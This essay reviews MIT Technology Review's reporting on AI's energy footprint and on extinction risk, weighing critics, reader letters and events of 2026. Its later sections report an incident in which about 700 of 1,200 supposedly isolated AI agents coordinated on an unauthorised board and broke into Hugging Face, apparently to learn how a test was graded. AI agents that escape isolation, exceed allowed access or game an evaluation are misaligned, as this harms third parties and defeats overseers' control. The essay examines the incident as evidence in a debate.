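The story's main example hid that difference. In it, someone organising a charity fundraiser asks 15 questions, makes 10 images and tries three times to make a short video, using 2.9 kilowatt-hours in all. *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, by the blogger Masley, breaks this down into about 29 watt-hours for the questions, 12 for the images and 2,832 for the videos. Video was therefore 98% of the total, and everything else used about as much energy as running a microwave for three minutes. Masley compared it to buying gum, an energy drink and a seven-course meal, and then complaining about how much you spend on gum.

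Masley was right that the story should have included the breakdown. The reporters must have had it to calculate the total, and one more sentence would have kept readers from feeling guilty about asking a chatbot a question. The video figure was also the least reliable, since it came from a single open model, and several of Masley's readers doubted it could be so high. He accepted the other figures, though, and recommended the story, which did say further down that ordinary users aren't responsible for most of AI's power demand.

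Masley also disputed the story's remark that without disclosure there was little information to work with. He assumed that Microsoft and OpenAI had 800,000 top-end chips running constantly at full power, only to answer a billion ChatGPT prompts a day. Even then, each prompt would use only 13.4 watt-hours. This upper limit is useful for arguing about whether individuals should feel guilty for using ChatGPT, but it's too imprecise for planning a power station. OpenAI later gave a figure about one-fortieth as large.

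#### From one request to the whole country

US data centres used about 200 terawatt-hours (200 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, roughly as much as Thailand, according to the summary in Energy Central's *We did the math on AI’s energy footprint*. By 2028, AI alone could use up to 326 terawatt-hours a year, enough for 22% of American households. O'Donnell and Crownhart (2025) wrote that data centres' share of the country's electricity might rise from 4.4% to 12%.

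These projections came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and they are the upper ends of wide ranges. The low estimate for AI in 2028 was 165 terawatt-hours, about half the high estimate of 326. The laboratory says that data centres' demand will "double or triple" by 2028. FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint* (2025) reports that the laboratory's researchers said companies and utilities disclose too little for anyone to make reasonable projections. The 326 figure is a good reason to plan for heavy demand, but it does not reliably predict how much there will be.

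People chatting can't account for the totals either. The story estimated that a billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 0.3 watt-hours each, would use 109 gigawatt-hours a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of what US data centres used in 2024.

Willison's objection helps explain the gap. He complained that discussions of AI's energy use lump together everything anyone might call AI. According to the story, AI began to change everything in 2017, and data centres had doubled their electricity use by 2023. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so most of that growth came before the boom in generative AI. The historical figures include older kinds of software, such as the systems that choose advertisements and recommend videos, while the table above covers chatbots and image generators. A reader who confuses the two will blame chatbots for much more electricity than they use. Willison still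 thought the story was broadly right that most individual prompts use very little energy but together add up to a substantial amount.

The series included a dissenting opinion piece by three academics at Carnegie Mellon University, Costa Samaras, Emma Strubell and Ramayya Krishnan. They argued that AI's energy impact was still small but that how governments and companies handled its growth would matter a great deal. This is compatible with the reporters' projections, because AI's energy use can be small nationally and still be growing fast, but it makes the main story's exploding-microwave animation seem a little exaggerated. Crownhart later argued in a column for the January/February 2026 issue that air conditioning was a bigger source of electricity demand than AI. The cover of that issue nevertheless had "Power hungry" on it, above a line about the massive amounts of energy that AI data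 centres require.

#### What OpenAI and Google published

Within weeks, OpenAI released a figure. In the same essay that promised cheap intelligence, Altman wrote in brackets that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining how it was calculated. Google followed with a full paper in August. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours.

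The magazine's awards entry says that these numbers validated its estimates, which is true only in a weak sense. Both fall between the small Llama model's 0.03 watt-hours and the large one's 1.9, but the top of that range is nearly 60 times the bottom, so almost any believable figure would have fallen inside it. The large model, which the reporters chose for the fundraiser's questions, used more than five times OpenAI's average and nearly eight times Google's median. The best estimate in the story was 0.3 watt-hours, which the reporters quoted from the research group Epoch AI. They added that the experts they consulted thought the real number was, if anything, higher. OpenAI's figure was slightly higher than Epoch AI's estimate, and Google's was lower.

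Doubling the chips' energy was a fairly accurate rule of thumb for other people's data centres. Elsworth and colleagues found that the right multiplier for Google was 1.72.

Google's figure has limits too. It leaves out training, images and video, and it is a median. According to the paper, a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median therefore fairly describes an ordinary question but can't be used to work out Google's total, because multiplying it by the number of prompts would miss much of the energy that the heavy ones use.

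All these numbers also go out of date quickly. Google says that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies that such a prompt used about 8 watt-hours a year earlier. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. That estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, and it is still less than a microwave uses in three seconds.

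## The dispute over the magazine's treatment of extinction risk

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. If the magazine talked its readers out of worrying about this risk and the danger turned out to be real, the mistake would matter far more than misplacing a clumsy robot on the AI Hype Index. At least one reader warned of this in 2023. Critics of hype have the opposite fear, that talk of extinction makes AI companies look more powerful and less responsible than they are.

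Honan does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks AI could cause human extinction. His search essay and signed letters are about other subjects. The opinions below come from his staff, chiefly Heaven, and from outside authors.

### Heaven's articles from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the methods behind chatbots, left Google to speak freely about their dangers. Heaven interviewed him that week. Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He thought they were already very close, and asked, "How do we survive that?"

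Hinton's reasons were partly technical. A language model of the time had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it stored far more knowledge than any one person. Copies of a model can also share what they learn almost instantly, which people cannot do. Heaven contrasted this with the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who expected machines to become smarter than people but saw no reason why that would make them dominate anyone. MIT Sloan reported that Hinton repeated his warning days later at EmTech Digital, a conference run by *MIT Technology Review*, which meant the magazine also benefited commercially from the alarm.

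By June hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Heaven responded with an article on how existential risk had become the biggest "meme" in AI. The blogger Jonathan Low (2023) reposted it as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*.

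Heaven took the basic argument from Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who had signed the statement. People might build a machine smarter than every other intelligence, they might be unable to control it, and it might do things they don't want, including killing them all. Heaven objected that such futures rest on a string of what-ifs, and Vold had conceded that any guess about when or how they might happen is "subjective and not empirically verifiable". Her argument establishes only that extinction is possible, since three events can each be possible without being at all likely to happen together.

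Most of the article is about why so many people had come to believe in the risk anyway. ChatGPT had made AI's abilities obvious to everybody, and talking to a machine is unnerving. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, said existential risk had "always been a good story". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw "no more evidence now than there was in 1950", and compared the belief to religious fervour. These may be good explanations of why the idea spread, but true ideas also spread for bad reasons, and much less of the article is about whether this one is true.

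Heaven went further in October 2025, in an essay calling AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. He argued that the idea survives for many of the same reasons conspiracy theories do. Its meaning keeps changing and its predicted arrival keeps being pushed back, so no failure ever counts against it, and believers expect it to bring either salvation or ruin. This argument works well against the term AGI, whose meaning does shift, but less well against the fear of extinction. As Heaven himself had said in 2023, a disaster might not require AGI, because dumb machines with too much leeway could also cause one.

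Two months later the magazine presented the other side in "Hype Correction". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported that "doomers", who think AI may well destroy humanity, had not changed their minds after a year of disappointment with new models. Officials in Washington thought they should have. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an introduction to the article on Lovely's own site, quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that the notion of imminent AGI has been harmful and is "now effectively proven wrong", though the forecast date had not yet arrived.

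### A reader's letter

The worried reader from 2023 posts as Jeffs on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years. He was responding to another of Heaven's articles, "Large language models aren't people. Let's stop testing them as if they were", which reported that models fail at some things preschool children can do and that their scores on tests written for humans may not mean much.

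Jeffs (2023), in *A Letter to the Editor of MIT Technology Review*, accepts nearly all of this. He agrees that the models lack basic human abilities, that nobody knows what goes on inside them, and that they are becoming more capable. Jeffs reads Heaven as concluding that people should ignore the hype. He concludes instead that they should be concerned, because people are bad at predicting when a new ability will emerge and because intelligence is a potent force that has put stronger animals at our mercy.

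He then asks, "At what point should we start worrying about AI?" People once thought it would be alarming if a machine could write code, win at Go or make art, but when machines did each of these things, people treated it as normal. A list of things AI can't do is reassuring only if whoever keeps it says in advance which success would change their mind. Otherwise, the magazine could keep publishing accurate but ever shorter lists of failures until a catastrophe happened.

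In fairness to Heaven, his article was mainly about measurement. But if a test designed for people is a poor measure of a model, then failing it is weak evidence of a limit, just as passing it is weak evidence of ability. Doubt about the tests should therefore leave readers less certain about both what models can do and what they can't, which is closer to Jeffs's position than to feeling calm about the risk.

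In March 2024 Jeffs added an update about a long article by Heaven on how language models do astonishing things that nobody can fully explain. Jeffs saw in it three of his own premises, that the models are mysterious, increasingly capable and unpredictable, and called this "a positive evolution". The change may partly reflect Heaven's choice of subject, since an article about unexplained abilities will naturally sound more open-minded than one about bad tests.

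### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that after Coxon's resignation Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI to behave as people want), put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then published an essay asking for the leading labs to slow down.

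The magazine published three pieces on all this within nine days, two by staff and one by outside authors.

Heaven wrote the first, and he found it hard to believe that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, who had all endorsed Amodei's call, really agreed. Months earlier, Elon Musk and Sam Altman had been attacking each other's reputations in court. Much of the alarm dated from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to the introduction on MIT Technology Review's Japanese site, a close look at the incident shows that the model was defective because its training had gone wrong, not that it was too clever to contain. The site's summary, which it credits to Anthropic's Claude, adds that a slowdown would mostly give the labs time to fix their internal disorder, and that real safety requires them to be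 transparent.

The magazine also held an online event for subscribers on whether AI will really kill us all. Subscribers sent more questions than Heaven and Grace Huckins could answer in half an hour, so the two answered some of them in writing. To the question "Am I going to die?" Huckins replied, in the version on MIT Technology Review's Japanese site, that everyone does eventually and that AI might well be the cause. AI-equipped drones already kill people in Ukraine. She thought it unlikely that AI would kill everybody, and had not begun stockpiling tinned food. But she found that the doomers' predictions about AI's capabilities and the difficulty of alignment had been uncomfortably accurate in recent years. She wrote that their worst predictions need not come true as well, but that this record was reason enough to take them seriously.

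The second answer, evidently Heaven's, is firmer. He says a person could die in an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure, which seems less outlandish to him than it once did. He considers an AI-designed pathogen or an economic collapse possible but unlikely, and he says AI could not kill all of us.

So there are two staff positions, and Huckins's is easier to defend. If Vold is right that judgements about an unprecedented event can't be checked against experience, that is as much a problem for a flat "no" as for Hubinger's 10%.

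The third piece, "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", appeared on 22 September. It was written by Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, who directs a computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington. The article, titled *「超知能」近づく？* in Japanese, describes a pattern in which a company announces that its software has done something astonishing or frightening, the press repeats the company's wording, and specialists who check the claim find that it amounts to much less. Gebru and Bender attribute the break-in to poor security and say the summer's mathematical results were less original than they looked.

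Their main complaint is about wording. Calling software a "superintelligence" or a "rogue model" attributes the company's actions to its product, according to the introduction to Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish translation. The company benefits because the product seems superhuman and the company doesn't have to answer for what it did. People who accept this language may also rush into policies that suit the companies, because they believe there is no time to ask anyone independent.

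### Do present limits predict future ones?

Jeffs has been right about capabilities so far. Much of what "Hype Correction" said about AI coding was out of date within months, and AI progressed even faster in mathematics. By mid-2026 an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Futurism reported that more than 150 mathematics experts responded to claims of this kind by signing a declaration warning governments not to "believe the hype". On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

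Gebru and Bender had some grounds for doubting the originality of such work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished research. OpenAI denies this. The dispute is about credit, and the proof is computer-checked and correct whoever had the idea first. In the same month, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, while protesting against AI companies' use of famous ones as a benchmark. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The opinion piece was a poor guide to what AI could do in mathematics over the next two months.

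These results make the first step of Vold's argument, that people might build a machine cleverer than themselves, considerably easier to believe. They have almost no bearing on the other two steps, because a system can prove theorems without being hard to control. Heaven could accept every one of these results and still answer "no", but he would have to base that answer on something other than the models' weaknesses.

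### Dangerous ability or poor safeguards?

The break-in at Hugging Face bears more directly on control. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own that summer.

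Coxon thinks the agents acted as part of a "general strategy" to understand how they would be graded. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, objects to this sort of language because it reads intentions into a model's behaviour. He is right that words like "strategy" can imply, without argument, that a model has a mind. But most of METR's findings hold without such words. Hundreds of programs that were meant to work separately worked together and broke into another company's computers.

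Gebru and Bender are also right that this was a security failure, because better isolation would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face. But agents from two years earlier would almost certainly have failed to do anything similar, even in the same badly isolated system. The incident required both capable agents and poor isolation, so it is evidence of both.

Heaven's diagnosis, that the model was defective rather than too clever, is less comforting than it sounds. People who worry about alignment fear that training will produce a capable system with the wrong aims, which is a defect of training. In Heaven's own 2023 article, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that an AI could be disastrous because it was broken rather than all-powerful. If such a system were given a goal, Hendrycks said, "it's going to take us for a weird ride". Agents that break into a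 company to learn how a test is marked fit that description well.

The incident did not come close to causing extinction. The agents were looking for information about a test, and people noticed, stopped them and wrote reports. But it is a small, real example of losing control of AI, and Whittaker did not think any such examples existed in 2023.

The worry that talk of "rogue" AI lets companies escape responsibility has not been borne out in court so far. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging that it was the foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Taking the danger seriously helps that case, because a company that has warned for years about uncontrollable AI will find it awkward to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

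### Are the companies' warnings self-serving?

Chollet had suggested to Heaven in 2023 that making people fear a product is a good way for a company to convince them it is powerful. In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport calls this practice "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a report, with a fancy animation, in which its trucks catch fire one after another, and then regretting that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The satire works because AI companies do talk like this. An executive who believes his product may kill everyone but keeps building it owes the public a better explanation than the existence of competitors.

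Even so, publicity is a poor explanation for many of the warnings. Hinton left his job. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic, by Salvaggio's account, and said that "neither company is acting responsibly", which hardly promotes either one. Gebru and Bender put his resignation in the same series of hyped events as the companies' own announcements, which seems to me the weakest part of their case. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some of them may be vain about the importance of their work, but they would still lose money if governments did what they asked.

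The executives' motives are harder to judge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a slowdown that applied to everybody would also protect the companies already ahead. Chatbot subscribers sued several of the companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. When Amodei set out his proposals in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. However, the proposals included outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Anthropic would be among the first companies subject to both, which is a reason to doubt that the proposals were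 only marketing.

Heaven's 2023 article also reported a subtler charge, that talk of distant catastrophe distracts regulators from present harms such as discriminatory hiring. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, still thinks that the companies profit from predictions of apocalypse, but she grants that the latest predictions have led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation. By then, a bipartisan safety bill had stalled in Congress, while states and cities were taking new action. People can also distrust the companies without dismissing the danger. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, advises readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

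A warning can be both self-serving and true, so guessing at motives won't settle much. Heaven's demand for transparency is more useful, because outsiders can check whether a company meets it. In the argument about the July break-in, for example, METR's investigation gave both sides evidence beyond OpenAI's own account.
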